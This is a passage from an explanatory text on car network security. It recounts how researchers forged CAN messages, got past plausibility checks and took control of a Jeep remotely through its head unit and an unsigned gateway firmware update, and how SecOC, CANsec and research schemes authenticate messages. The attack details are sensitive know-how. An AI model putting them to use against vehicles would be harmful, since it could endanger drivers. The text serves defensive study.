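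The challenge-and-response procedure was supposed to deal with the second problem, but Valasek and Miller found it weak in both cars. The Ford's parking ECU always sent the same challenge, so anyone who had recorded one correct response could reuse it. They found the secrets for the other Ford ECUs in the software that dealers use. The Prius's ECUs changed their challenge after a number of wrong answers, which made guessing impractical, but most of the car's diagnostic functions did not require the procedure.

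A speed limit also depends on where the ECU gets the speed. An attacker on the bus can also forge the speed if it arrives in a CAN frame, but cannot easily change the reading from a sensor wired directly to the ECU.

The Prius's parking assistant steered only in reverse, but its ECU read the car's gear from a CAN message, so the researchers could turn the wheel in drive by forging that message. This worked only below about 4 mph until they flooded the bus with false speed messages, which made some ECUs unresponsive and removed that limit. The wheel jerked too imprecisely for them to drive the car remotely, but violently enough to crash it.

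Carmakers also did not consistently restrict commands by vehicle speed. The command that cut off the Ford's engine worked at any speed and did not require the attacker to open a diagnostic session. Another command, which turned off the brake lights among other things, had to be sent while the car was stationary, but its effect continued once the car was moving.

### What counters and checksums can detect

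Many safety-related messages contain a counter and a checksum in the data field, in addition to the frame's CRC. The checksum can also catch errors that arise inside an ECU before it calculates the CRC, and the counter lets receivers detect missing messages or a sender stuck repeating the same message.

Suppose a message contains a braking request of 40, a counter at 7, and a checksum equal to their sum, 47. (Real messages use other formats.) If a memory fault changes the 40 to 44, the sum is 51, which doesn't match the checksum, so the receiver rejects the message. If the sender's software freezes and repeats the message, the counter stays at 7, which the receiver can also detect.

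An attacker who wants a braking request of 90 reads the last counter value from the bus, adds one to get 8, and writes 98 as the checksum. The message passes both tests. The attacker needs to know the rule but not a secret, and anyone who can record enough messages or read an ECU's software can learn the rule.

The Prius's ECUs ignored messages with a wrong checksum, and its collision-braking system stopped responding if the counter did not advance. Valasek and Miller worked out both rules and wrote a program to fill in the correct values. The Jeep's checksum was more complicated, and they could not work it out from recorded traffic alone. They found the calculation in the software for the Jeep's parking ECU, and it worked for every message they were interested in.

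Without a secret key, a more complicated formula gives the attacker some extra work once. After that, the forged messages pass the same check as genuine ones.

### The Jeep at full speed

In 2015, the Jeep's checks had kept the most dangerous steering and braking attacks to low speeds. A year later, Miller and Valasek presented ways around many of these limits at the Black Hat security conference. The abstract of *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (Miller and Valasek, 2016) describes safety-critical systems as "often resilient" to forged messages.

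Miller and Valasek had studied why the Jeep blocked sudden steering and braking above 5 mph, Fowler (2016) reports in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*. Their videos showed the car turning so sharply at speed that it left skid marks, and another time going into a ditch beside a cornfield. They could also apply the brakes and make the car accelerate.

Miller and Valasek again relied mainly on silencing the ECU that sent the genuine messages. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*, they put that ECU into its software update mode, which took it offline and stopped its messages from conflicting with the forged ones. They used a different method to take over the cruise control.

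Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, replied that the researchers had not found a new way to enter the car remotely. It also noted that their Jeep lacked the previous year's recall software, which it argued would have prevented anyone from carrying out the attack remotely. Miller and Valasek disputed this, but their demonstration could not settle the question because they had connected their laptop directly to the car.

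The researchers also wanted cars to detect attacks and respond. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that they attacked the Jeep successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its ECUs tens of times, yet it never reported a problem to the manufacturer or took "any significant defensive action at all". That seems a little harsh, because the Jeep did turn functions off when messages conflicted. But each ECU reacted separately, and no part of the car treated the conflict as a sign of an attack.

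Miller recommends that ECUs verify new software before they install it, that carmakers separate critical networks from the rest, and that cars monitor their networks for unusual behaviour. A car that detects an attack could warn the driver and disable the features that are easiest to misuse. Miller thinks established techniques from corporate networks are enough for all of this. The recommendations do not include message authentication, although it is the most direct remedy for forged frames.

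### How much the plausibility checks achieved

The checks made the attack harder. Miller and Valasek had years of experience and the dealer's diagnostic equipment, and they still needed further research to get from steering the Jeep at walking pace to steering it at speed. An attacker with less time or skill might well have stopped at the first limit. The checks also needed no cryptographic keys and added no traffic to the bus.

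Plausibility checks work best when a function has a narrow legitimate use, as parking assistance does. An ECU that can measure the car's speed independently can refuse every parking request at high speed without knowing who sent it. Engineers can put fixed limits on an AI agent's commands in the same way.

Collision braking is much harder to protect in this way, because a genuine request may come at high speed, without warning, and while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. A forged request can look identical. The brake controller could compare the request with data from a second sensor, but if those data also arrive over the bus, an attacker may be able to forge them too.

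Limits on the size of a command help even when the ECU can't tell whether the command is genuine. The Prius's 5-degree lane-keeping limit prevented a forged message from turning the wheel all the way, though Valasek and Miller note that 5 degrees is a lot on a narrow road or in fast traffic. A smaller limit would have made the system less able to steer a drifting car back into its lane.

### The objection that the attacker was already in the car

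Carmakers could respond to all of these experiments by pointing out that the attacker needed a cable connection to the car. Fiat Chrysler told SecurityWeek in 2016 that the new attacks required "prolonged physical access", extensive technical knowledge and a long time to write code. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) also said the owner would have to let the attacker tamper with the car's software and then ride along with a laptop. Violet Blue, Engadget's security writer, considered the attack more or less harmless.

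This is mostly right as an estimate of the risk to drivers, because an attacker who has to sit in the car can attack only one car at a time. Fowler reports that Miller and Valasek said the average person did not need to worry about their 2016 attack.

But the objection is about how an attacker reaches the bus, and the brake controller receives the same frame whether a laptop or a compromised radio sends it. The experiments used a cable to stand in for an ECU an attacker had already taken over. That was a fair substitute only if someone could take over an ECU without touching the car. Engadget itself mentions one possible route, the wireless accessories that some drivers leave plugged into the diagnostic port.

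The 2010 experiments required prior physical access to the car. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the same team's next paper, concedes in its abstract that critics had "justifiably" seen such a threat as unrealistic. The paper, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, then tests whether an attacker could get in from outside.

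## How remote attackers reached the bus of an unmodified Jeep

Checkoway and colleagues found several ways to break into a car without plugging anything into it themselves. They tested a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 ECUs. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of these cars in one year. They looked for flaws in the parts that take in outside data, such as the disc player and the cellular unit, and built working attacks on them. Each attack gave them control of all the car's computer systems.

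| Way in | What the attacker has to do | Would anyone notice? | Scale, as the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with a software update | Get a disc into each car | Yes | Small |
| Disc with an altered song | Get someone to play it | Yes, the disc seems faulty | Medium |
| Workshop diagnostic device | Get onto the workshop's network | No | Small, or much larger if the attack spreads from device to device |
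| Bluetooth, through a phone | Get a malicious app onto a phone paired with the car | No | Large |
| Bluetooth, directly | Stay near the running car and guess its PIN | No | Small |
| Cellular network | Call the car | No | Large |

Guessing the PIN took a quarter of an hour in one trial, and 12.5 and 13.5 hours in two others. The cellular unit did ask callers to prove who they were, but because of a programming error it accepted certain wrong answers to about one challenge in 256. An attacker could keep calling until one got through. To show that distance no longer mattered, the researchers took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command. (For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.)

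Nearly all the flaws were where one company's code met another's. For example, a supplier's modem software could handle messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code connecting it to the rest of the cellular unit was written for messages not much longer than 100 bytes. A longer message overwrote part of the unit's memory, which let the attacker run new code. Carmakers often don't have the source code for the ECUs they buy, so they have difficulty finding such mismatches.

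Separate buses did not contain the attacks either. An attacker who controlled any ECU could cross from one bus to the other by reprogramming an ECU connected to both, as in the 2010 experiments. The researchers had guessed that the carmaker separated the buses for security, but people in the industry told them the reason was often bandwidth and ease of integration.

### Why Miller and Valasek chose the Jeep

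Checkoway and colleagues did not name the car or publish the details of their attacks. When Miller and Valasek demonstrated their cable attacks on the Ford and the Prius in 2013, carmakers still objected that an attacker would need physical access. Miller told Scientific American in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* that the two decided to show they could attack a car remotely "since the manufacturers blew us off".

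Before attacking the Jeep, Valasek and Miller (2014) compared the designs of 21 vehicles from model years 2006 to 2015 in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*. The survey divides a remote attack on a car's physical functions into three stages: the attacker takes over an ECU that receives signals from outside, gets messages from there to an ECU that controls something like the brakes, and makes that ECU do something unsafe. It rates nearly all of the vehicles on their number of wireless entry points, their network layout, and how much of the car a computer can physically control.

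The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was the only car to get the worst rating in all three categories. Its weak layout was not unusual, since in 6 of the 14 cars from model year 2014, at least one ECU with a wireless link shared a network with an ECU that could physically control the car. Cars were also gaining computers. The Range Rover had 41 ECUs in 2010 and 98 in 2014.

The researchers had not looked for actual flaws in most of these cars, so the survey could only measure how much opportunity each car gave an attacker. They ranked the 2014 Dodge Viper as the least hackable because a computer could physically control few of its functions. A year later, Fiat Chrysler recalled the Viper along with the Jeep because their radios had the same fault.

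### Four links between a phone and the brakes

The 2015 attack went through the Jeep's head unit, the central computer for radio, navigation and connectivity. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) reports that this unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, so no separate network isolated it from the steering. To reach the brakes from a distant phone, the researchers needed four parts of the system to accept their input, and each did so without checking whether they were authorized to send it.

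The first was the cellular network. Valasek and Miller had started with the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and cost owners $34.99 a month. They then bought some small cell towers, made for homes with poor reception, because they expected Sprint, the carrier that connected the cars, to block traffic between two customers' devices. Sprint didn't block it, so Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could reach the Jeep in St. Louis over an ordinary Sprint connection.

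The cars were not reachable from the open internet, but anyone could join Sprint's network by buying a phone, and the network did not filter traffic between customers' devices. Such a filter would have limited this attack to short range, so an attacker would have had to be near each car. A car needs to exchange data with its maker's servers but has little reason to accept connections from strangers. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues had recommended that carmakers use incoming calls only to wake a car, which would then contact the maker itself.

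The second link was a service that programs on the head unit used to send each other requests. It also accepted requests from the network without requiring a password, and one of its functions ran any command sent to it, so the researchers could take over the head unit without a sophisticated exploit. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, wrote in a chronology for the regulator that someone had unintentionally left the connection open and that the radio's firewall let outside devices in by default.

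From the head unit, an attacker could already track the car's location, turn up the music, change the fan speed and disable the radio's knobs. The designers could have prevented this by limiting the service to programs on the head unit or by requiring every request to carry proof of who sent it. Either measure would also have closed the Wi-Fi route, which used the same service.

This mistake is very similar to the one in CAN. The designers of the service presumably expected requests only from programs inside the head unit, just as the designers of an ECU expect frames only from nodes the carmaker installed. Neither the service nor the ECU could detect when messages came from somewhere else.

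Controlling the head unit did not let the attackers move the car, because its main processor, which ran its programs, could not send CAN frames. The third link was a second chip, which served as a gateway and was the only one that could send them. The carmaker normally updated this chip's firmware (the software stored in it) through the main processor, and the chip accepted any firmware it received. Valasek and Miller studied the original firmware, wrote a modified version that would send any frame they wanted, and installed it remotely.

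The usual protection is code signing. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key before it accepts the update. The chip doesn't need to hold the private key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart still can't sign new firmware.

Miller thinks this one check would have made the attack so much harder that he and Valasek would probably have given up, having shown only that they could take over the head unit. He made that judgement several years later, and it is only about how long two researchers would have persisted. A government with more money and time might have looked for a flaw in the firmware already on the chip. But code signing would probably have deterred most attackers, and it needs no change to the bus or to any other ECU.

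At the fourth link, the ECUs accepted the frames, as they had accepted frames from a laptop, because they did not authenticate messages. Authentication would have helped only if the head unit did not hold the keys for steering and braking messages. The ECUs still applied the plausibility checks described above.

### What the attack could do, and to how many cars

In the demonstration that made their attack famous, Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep on a St. Louis highway from 10 miles away. The magazine Wired described the test on 21 July 2015. *Fiat Chrysler issues recall of 1.4 million vehicles over long-feared problem* (Kessler, 2015) reports that the driver had agreed to take part. According to a summary in the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), the researchers disabled the transmission, and the driver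 had to stop and restart the car to restore it. At lower speeds they could also stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes, but they could steer only in reverse.

The target car only had to be switched on. Its driver did not have to click on anything or connect a device, and nobody had to tamper with the car beforehand.

To estimate how many vehicles were exposed, Valasek and Miller searched the carrier's network for cars with the open service. They did not attack these cars. One search found 2,695 vehicles, of which 21 were duplicates. The researchers then borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. If you catch and release fish in a small pond, you will soon catch the same ones again, so a low number of repeats suggests a large population. Their calculation gave:

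2,694 × 2,694 / 19 ≈ 382,000 vehicles

With the margin of error, Miller and Valasek's estimate was between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles. They conceded that their search did not quite meet the estimation method's assumptions. The later recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, and they called their estimate "a bit low". Some of the difference may come from cars that were rarely switched on during the search. The recall also included a small number of vehicles that needed a software fix unrelated to the remote attack.

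Because the cars shared a network, a car under an attacker's control could have searched for other cars and attacked them in the same way, spreading the attack without further human action. The researchers did not build such a worm, and asked their readers not to.

### From the first report to the recall

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about each problem as they found it. The dates below come from the timelines of the researchers, the company and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

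| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Fiat Chrysler learns of the open connection from an outside security test |
| July 2014 | Fiat Chrysler starts to close it in new cars of model year 2015 |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report the open service to the company |
| March 2015 | They report that they can reprogram the gateway chip, and that they will present their findings in August |
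| May 2015 | They report that the service is open over the cellular network and not just over Wi-Fi |
| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler informs NHTSA |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases a software update |
| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| 23 July 2015 | Sprint blocks access to the service nationwide (the researchers give 24 July), and Fiat Chrysler files its recall report |
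| 24 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler announces the recall, and NHTSA opens an inquiry |

Senator Edward Markey criticised the company for waiting "nearly nine months" before the recall, in the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Senator Markey Statement on Fiat Chrysler Recall* (2015). That counts from the researchers' first report. By the company's own chronology, it had known of the open connection for 18 months, and had begun to fix new cars a year before it offered a fix to people who already owned one. (Valasek and Miller's search still found some 2015 models with the open service. They may have left the factory before the change.)

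Fiat Chrysler may not have understood at first how serious the problem was. The researchers did not report the route to the CAN bus until March 2015, or the nationwide reach until May. But the company already knew in January 2014 that the radio accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. Such a flaw can easily look like a problem with the radio alone if no one asks what else the radio is connected to.

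The company first planned to issue a technical service bulletin, a notice mainly for dealers, and write to the owners instead of recalling the vehicles. Kessler reports that NHTSA's staff were particularly alarmed that an attacker could make a car crash. NHTSA decided that the danger was great enough to need a recall, which the law requires if a fault creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A recall also obliges the carmaker to report regularly on how many vehicles it has repaired.

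Fiat Chrysler agreed to the recall but never agreed that the cars had a defect in the legal sense. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the number of vehicles at 1,416,903 and describes the attack as requiring "physical access to a subject vehicle". Miller and Valasek did take a Jeep apart to develop the attack, but the description is misleading about the risk to other owners, because the researchers could then have reached those owners' cars without physical access.

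It was the first safety recall for a hacking threat. Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, said it set "an important precedent" for how the agency and the industry would respond to such flaws.

### What the fixes closed

Sprint's block targeted the first link in the attack. It covered the whole country a day after its first successful test and required no action from owners, but it left unpatched cars open to nearby attackers. FCA US said the remaining attack range was about 30 metres and that about 3% of owners had a Wi-Fi subscription. Valasek and Miller added that someone with their own small cell tower could still get in from close by.

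The software update changed the second link so that the car no longer accepted incoming connections and the firewall blocked outside devices by default. But owners had to install it from a USB drive or go to a dealer. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by October 2015, 80% by July 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017. That is a high completion rate, but it took two years to reach, and for much of that time hundreds of thousands of cars relied on the carrier's block alone.

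Neither fix changed the CAN buses or the ECUs that drove the brakes and steering. In describing the update, FCA US mentioned the open connection and the firewall, but no check on new firmware for the gateway chip. An attacker who found another way into the head unit might therefore have been able to reuse the rest of the attack chain. The two fixes were still the right ones to make first, because they quickly removed the known remote route and engineers could not have redesigned the network of a car already on the road.

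The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, likewise called updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity" in its note on the Jeep. It advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and communication systems, or to limit access to them carefully. Complete isolation is hard because, as Valasek and Miller had pointed out in their survey, the two sides usually have some data to exchange. A gateway therefore has to connect them, and an attacker can target the gateway.

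NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) lists the questions for the agency's own inquiry, including whether the remedy worked and whether Harman, the radio's supplier, had sold similar units for other cars. The inquiry's closing summary, *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, reports a second recall, of 7,810 Jeep Renegades, and concludes that the remedies seem to have worked. According to SC Magazine's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack*, the agency found that Harman's units in other makers' cars were not vulnerable.

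NHTSA also reviewed 30 complaints and reports from owners who suspected hacking. All but four came in after the Wired article, most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning, and the agency could not confirm any of them. Probably nobody used this attack against the public. The records can't prove this, though, because the attack left "almost no forensic evidence", according to Miller, and the Jeep never reported the researchers' own attacks. A driver whose engine stalled would have had no good way to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

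NHTSA's later work relied mostly on guidance and cooperation. In *NHTSA Cybersecurity Research*, Martin and Carter, two of the agency's researchers, report that NHTSA encouraged carmakers to set up a centre for sharing information about threats, which became fully operational in January 2016. That October, the agency published draft best practices for comment. Martin and Carter think an attack that needs physical access does not change the risk much, but write that the risk "increases greatly" once someone can reach the CAN bus wirelessly.

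### Other cars with an unprotected gateway

More than one carmaker's vehicles had the weakness behind the Jeep attack's third link. In 2016, Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, attacked a Tesla Model S. According to Miller, that car also had a gateway to keep a compromised head unit from sending CAN frames directly, and the group got past it as he and Valasek had, by reprogramming the gateway, which did not verify its new code. Five years earlier, Checkoway and colleagues had crossed between their sedan's buses in much the same way, and their paper recommended secure, authenticated software updates.

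Three groups, working on cars from three manufacturers, each replaced the software on the gateway that separated outside communications from the critical controls, and so got past it. Three cars are a small sample, and Miller and Valasek picked the Jeep because it looked vulnerable. But the attacks took very similar routes to the brakes even though they got into the cars in very different ways. This suggests that the designers relied on the gateway's position in the network to make it a barrier, without making sure that attackers couldn't replace its software.

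Tesla added code signing to its gateway after the attack. Miller wrote in 2019 that he wanted to know how many other carmakers had done the same, how many of their ECUs checked new software, and how many cars had a gateway between the head unit and the steering. Carmakers did not publish this information, and he suspected they did not share it with each other either. He was also disappointed that so few groups had taken up the research. He and Valasek had released more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools, but Keen Security Lab was the only group he knew of that had produced similar work.

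By August 2025, Miller and Valasek were both working at General Motors. Their keynote that month, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, covered how the compromise had happened, what carmakers had changed since, and where they expected car security to go next (Miller and Valasek, 2025).

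## Adding authentication to CAN afterwards

The standard way to authenticate CAN messages today is Secure Onboard Communication, or SecOC. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common standards for ECU software, first released it on 31 October 2014, according to the change history in its *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2022). Miller and Valasek first told Fiat Chrysler about the Jeep's open service that same month. SecOC leaves the CAN protocol unchanged by putting an authentication tag in the data field. CAN controllers handle a protected frame like any other, and software on each ECU computes and checks the tags.

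### How SecOC protects a message

Suppose a camera ECU needs to request firm braking. It shares a 128-bit secret key with the brake controller, and both count the messages between them. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes how the request is then authenticated.

The camera ECU joins a 16-bit message-type number, the braking request and the full freshness value. From these and the key, it computes a 128-bit result using AES-CMAC, a standard algorithm, and keeps only the first 24 or 28 bits as the tag. It adds the tag and the last few bits of the freshness value after the request in the frame, sends the frame, and then adds one to its counter.

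The brake controller works out the full freshness value from the few bits in the frame and its own count. It repeats the calculation on the data it received and compares the start of the result with the tag. If they match, it passes the request to the braking software. If they don't, it may try the next possible freshness value, in case it has missed some messages. It discards the message after a number of failed attempts chosen by the carmaker.

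Suppose the frame contains only the last four bits of the counter, its remainder after dividing by 16. The brake controller last accepted message 1,000,003 and now receives a frame marked 6, so it uses the next number that fits, 1,000,006. If an attacker then replays message 1,000,003, which is marked 3, the next number that fits is 1,000,019. The correct tag for that number is different, so the replay fails. The controller loses count only if it misses at least 16 messages in a row.

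AUTOSAR defines three standard profiles:

| Profile | Tag | Freshness bits in the frame | Room for data in a classical frame | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 bits | 8 | 4 bytes | Not restricted |
| 2 | 24 bits | None | 5 bytes | Only if the ECUs have no synchronized freshness value |
| 3 | 28 bits | 4 (of 64) | 4 bytes | CAN |

Profile 2 uses no freshness value at all, so a recorded message remains valid. (Wagner and colleagues give Profile 3 a 24-bit tag, but AUTOSAR's text says 28.)

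Short tags solve much of the traffic problem. With Profile 3, a message with two bytes of data fits in one frame and takes at most 115 bits, compared with 345 with a full-length tag. A message with eight bytes of data needs a second frame for the tag, which AUTOSAR allows, and takes up to 230 bits. Six of these messages every 5 milliseconds would use about 55% of a 500 kbit/s bus, but they would not fit with full-length tags and freshness values.

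Carmakers can also configure SecOC to accept messages that fail the check, which may help during development but would make the tags useless in a finished car.

### How long it takes to guess a tag

An attacker without the key can send a forged message with a random tag and hope that it is right. A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴ possible values, so one guess in about 16.8 million succeeds. Genuine messages keep advancing the counter, which changes the correct tag, so a wrong guess does not narrow down the remaining possibilities. The average number of guesses is therefore the full 16.8 million and not half of that. At 100 guesses a second:

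16,777,216 / 100 ≈ 168,000 seconds ≈ 47 hours

| Tag length | Possible values | Average time at 100 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 16.8 million | 47 hours |
| 28 bits | 268 million | 31 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 billion years |

These times assume that the receiver checks each message against one freshness value. If it tries three, each guess is about three times as likely to succeed, and the 47 hours shrink to about 16. An attacker could also guess faster. At 3,700 frames a second, about the most a 500 kbit/s bus can carry, guessing a 24-bit tag would take 76 minutes on average, though such a flood would be very easy to detect.

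According to AUTOSAR, the US standards institute NIST generally considers authentication tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. AUTOSAR allows shorter tags but calls for a security expert to judge each case.

A 24-bit authentication code seems reasonable for most driving functions. A successful guess gets one message accepted, and the real sender contradicts it a few milliseconds later, so an attacker would need a long run of successful guesses to keep a car braking or turning. The risk is greater for a command that has to work only once, such as one that unlocks the doors or puts an ECU into a diagnostic mode.

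A limit on failed attempts would help, but AUTOSAR's protocol only requires the receiver to discard a message that fails the check. A lockout would be awkward on CAN because the receiver cannot identify which node is sending the bad tags. If it stopped accepting braking requests after a hundred bad tags, an attacker could disable automatic braking by sending that many.

### A valid tag proves only that some key holder sent the message

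Many CAN messages have several receivers. Each receiver that checks the tags needs the key, so it can also forge messages from the sender. If the dashboard also checks the camera's braking requests in order to show a warning, an attacker who takes over the dashboard can forge those requests, and the brake controller will find their tags valid.

Wagner and colleagues describe SecOC as relying on a group key of this kind and call the weakness "a known and accepted risk". SecOC still stops outsiders, because they don't have the key. Wagner and colleagues mention, for example, devices that criminals use to steal cars by sending forged CAN messages. But SecOC does not stop an attacker who has taken over an ECU in the group.

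The camera could instead share a different key with each receiver and send a separate tag to each. But if it divided a 28-bit tag among four receivers, each would get 7 bits. An attacker could then fool any one of them after 128 guesses on average, which would take about 1.3 seconds at 100 guesses a second.

Digital signatures would also solve the problem, because receivers can check them without being able to create them. AUTOSAR's protocol supports signatures, but a sender can't shorten one as it can a tag. A receiver checks a tag by recomputing it, so it can compare just part of the tag, but checking a signature requires all of it. Wagner and colleagues put the minimum length of a signature at about 32 bytes, which would fill four classical CAN frames.

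### Other ways to authenticate a broadcast

CANAuth, one of many alternatives researchers have proposed, makes room for a longer tag. Van Herrewege and colleagues published it in 2011. An ordinary CAN controller reads each bit about three-quarters of the way through its duration, so a faster chip can send extra bits before that moment without changing what ordinary controllers read. These extra bits carry a 32-bit counter and an 80-bit tag, so the frame takes no longer to send and keeps all its data bytes.

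The extra bits must be sent at least 40 times as fast as the normal ones, which requires new controllers. CANAuth also keeps the group key, so every node that checks a message must know it. Its designers called this a major drawback, although they wanted to prove only that some trusted node had sent the message.

*LiBrA-CAN* (Groza, Murvay and colleagues, 2017), which proposes a different scheme, points out that a diagnostic tool that only listens to the bus would need the keys for every message it checks. An attacker who took over the tool could therefore forge all of those messages.

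*vatiCAN* (Nürnberger and Rossow, 2016) sends a 64-bit tag in a second frame after the original. Older ECUs can still read the original message and ignore the tag. The receiver can prepare to act while it waits for the tag. For example, a brake controller could move the pads to the disc, then apply them once the tag arrives.

Their prototype added a delay of 3.3 milliseconds on a simple 16 MHz processor. At 100 km/h a car travels about 9 centimetres in that time. (The paper gives 0.9 metres, which seems to be a slip.) They still thought that even a millisecond of delay might be too much for brakes. Using traffic from a VW Passat, they also calculated that the bus load would rise from 13.4% to 16.2% if 3 of the 13 senders used tags.

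vatiCAN has the group-key weakness wherever ECUs share a key, but it adds another defence. Each protected ECU watches for messages with its own identifier, which no other node should send. This works even if the attacker has the key, but it would probably fail if the attacker had silenced the genuine ECU first, as Miller and Valasek did in the Jeep. CAN in Automation reports that some transceivers, the chips that connect an ECU to the wires, already destroy such frames without using any cryptography.

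*Delayed key release*, the method that Groza and Murvay studied, does identify the sender. Each key has expired by the time the sender reveals it, so receivers can't use it to forge new messages. But they have to store each message until its key arrives, so a brake controller can't trust a request right away. Groza and colleagues consider delays of a few milliseconds achievable but too long for communication inside a car. Faster buses and better components would shorten the delays but make CAN more expensive.

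LiBrA-CAN splits the keys between nodes. In a simplified version, a sender has three receivers, A, B and C, and three keys. A and B know the first key, A and C the second, and B and C the third. The sender uses all three keys, and each receiver checks the two parts made with keys it has. If an attacker takes over A and tries to fool B, the forgery fails because A lacks the key that B and C share. If the attacker controls both A and B, however, they have all three keys and can fool C.

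The full scheme also mixes the tags mathematically, so that one wrong tag corrupts the others and makes a forgery easier to detect. Groza and colleagues assume that compromised ECUs are in the minority, which fits the known attacks. But the tags must get larger or weaker as the number of receivers increases.

Wagner and colleagues took another approach in 2025 with CAIBA, which adds a device called an authenticator that changes tags while they are on the wire. Each sender shares one key with its receivers and another with the authenticator alone. The sender computes a tag with each key and combines the two into a single tag that has a 1 wherever they differ.

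For example, suppose the receivers' tag is 1011 and the authenticator's tag is 0110. The sender transmits 1101. The authenticator computes 0110 and flips the second and third bits as they pass, so the receivers read 1011 and accept the message. A compromised dashboard imitating the sender can compute 1011 but not 0110. If it sends 1011, the authenticator flips the same two bits, and the receivers read 1101 and reject the message. The authenticator doesn't have the receivers' key, so it can't forge messages on its own either.

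This requires turning dominant bits into recessive ones, which CAN normally makes impossible. Wagner and colleagues did this by connecting a second transceiver with its two wires swapped, which cancels most of the voltage difference. Receivers that already use SecOC should need no changes, but senders need new controllers.

In their measurements, computing both tags took up to 51% longer than computing a SecOC tag. Their prototype used a controller built in software and reached only 40 kbit/s, less than a tenth of the speed of a typical fast bus in a car. It lost no frames below 35 kbit/s. They did not build the hardware needed for normal speeds, and they couldn't test CAIBA with a real car's SecOC messages because they did not have the car's key.

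The authenticator is also a new point of failure. Wagner and colleagues suggest switching to a spare if it stops working, or falling back to unprotected CAN while warning the driver and perhaps limiting the car's speed. The fallback seems risky, since an attacker who can trigger it can remove the protection.

| Scheme | Where the tag goes | Can one compromised receiver imitate the sender? | Main cost |
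|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC | Data field or second frame | Yes | Less room for data |
| CANAuth | Extra bits inside the frame | Yes | Much faster controllers |
| vatiCAN | Second frame | Yes, if it has the key, but the sender may notice | Delay and extra frames |
| Delayed key release | Extra frames | No | Receivers must wait before they can trust a message |
| LiBrA-CAN | Extra frames, or the same frame on CAN FD | Not on its own | Longer or weaker tags as receivers are added |
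| CAIBA | Data field | No | New controllers for senders and an authenticator on the bus |

Of the schemes they reviewed, Wagner and colleagues knew of only one, SecOC, that was used in a commercial product. Carmakers can add SecOC as software, which probably matters more to them than its weakness against compromised ECUs.

### Longer frames and CANsec

CAN FD removes the need for very short tags. A 64-byte frame can hold a 64-bit tag and a full 64-bit freshness value and still leave 48 bytes for data. The tag is then impractical to guess, and receivers no longer have to reconstruct the counter. Most carmakers have moved some of their networks to CAN FD, mainly for the engine and transmission, according to CAN in Automation (CiA, 2026). But the receivers still share a key, and Wagner and colleagues consider even 64 bytes too few for signatures.

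CAN XL, which the ISO standard has included since 2024, raises the payload limit to 2,048 bytes and the speed to up to 20 Mbit/s. A signature fits easily in a frame that size, though ECUs would still need time to compute and check it. CAN XL also has separate fields for a frame's priority and its address or subject, which classical CAN combines in the identifier.

CiA is developing CANsec, a security protocol for CAN XL based on MACsec, an established protocol that protects Ethernet links. *CANsec*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPMS, describes how it works. Engineers group nodes into secure zones whose members share secret information. The sender adds a header with a channel number and a freshness value before the data, and a tag after it. The sender can also encrypt the data so that nodes outside the zone can't read it.

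The nodes may use each freshness value only once with the same key, so they must change keys after 2³² messages. A node that sends one message every 5 milliseconds would reach that limit after about eight months of continuous driving.

SecOC usually runs in software and can put a heavy load on an ECU's processor. CANsec moves the work into the controller hardware. In a test at 20 Mbit/s, Fraunhofer IPMS measured 2.7 microseconds to encrypt and tag a frame, 73 to transmit it, and 2.3 to check and decrypt it. A controller can prepare the next frame while it sends the current one, so the protection usually causes no delay between frames. (Fraunhofer IPMS licenses its own CANsec design to manufacturers, so it has an interest in these results.)

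CANsec still has the group-key problem. Fraunhofer IPMS writes that a receiver who gets a valid tag can assume only that one of the key's owners sent the frame. Small zones reduce the number of possible impostors. The white paper lists no countermeasure against a node that floods the bus with top-priority frames.

In March 2026, CiA still listed the CANsec specification as a working draft. In June, it released version 1.0.0 as a draft specification proposal, which only CiA members can read. At the end of July, CiA (2026) still described it as a draft specification proposal and noted that it does not define how nodes exchange or distribute keys. Carmakers therefore have to decide which ECUs get which keys, and most of the protection against a compromised ECU depends on that decision.

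### What carmakers do and what regulators ask for

Carmakers use SecOC in current vehicles, according to Fraunhofer IPMS, and Wagner and colleagues write that several vendors are adopting it. It is much harder to find out which messages carmakers protect with it. A car can use SecOC on some messages and still accept unauthenticated steering commands, so the presence of SecOC is weak evidence of how well a particular car would resist an attack.

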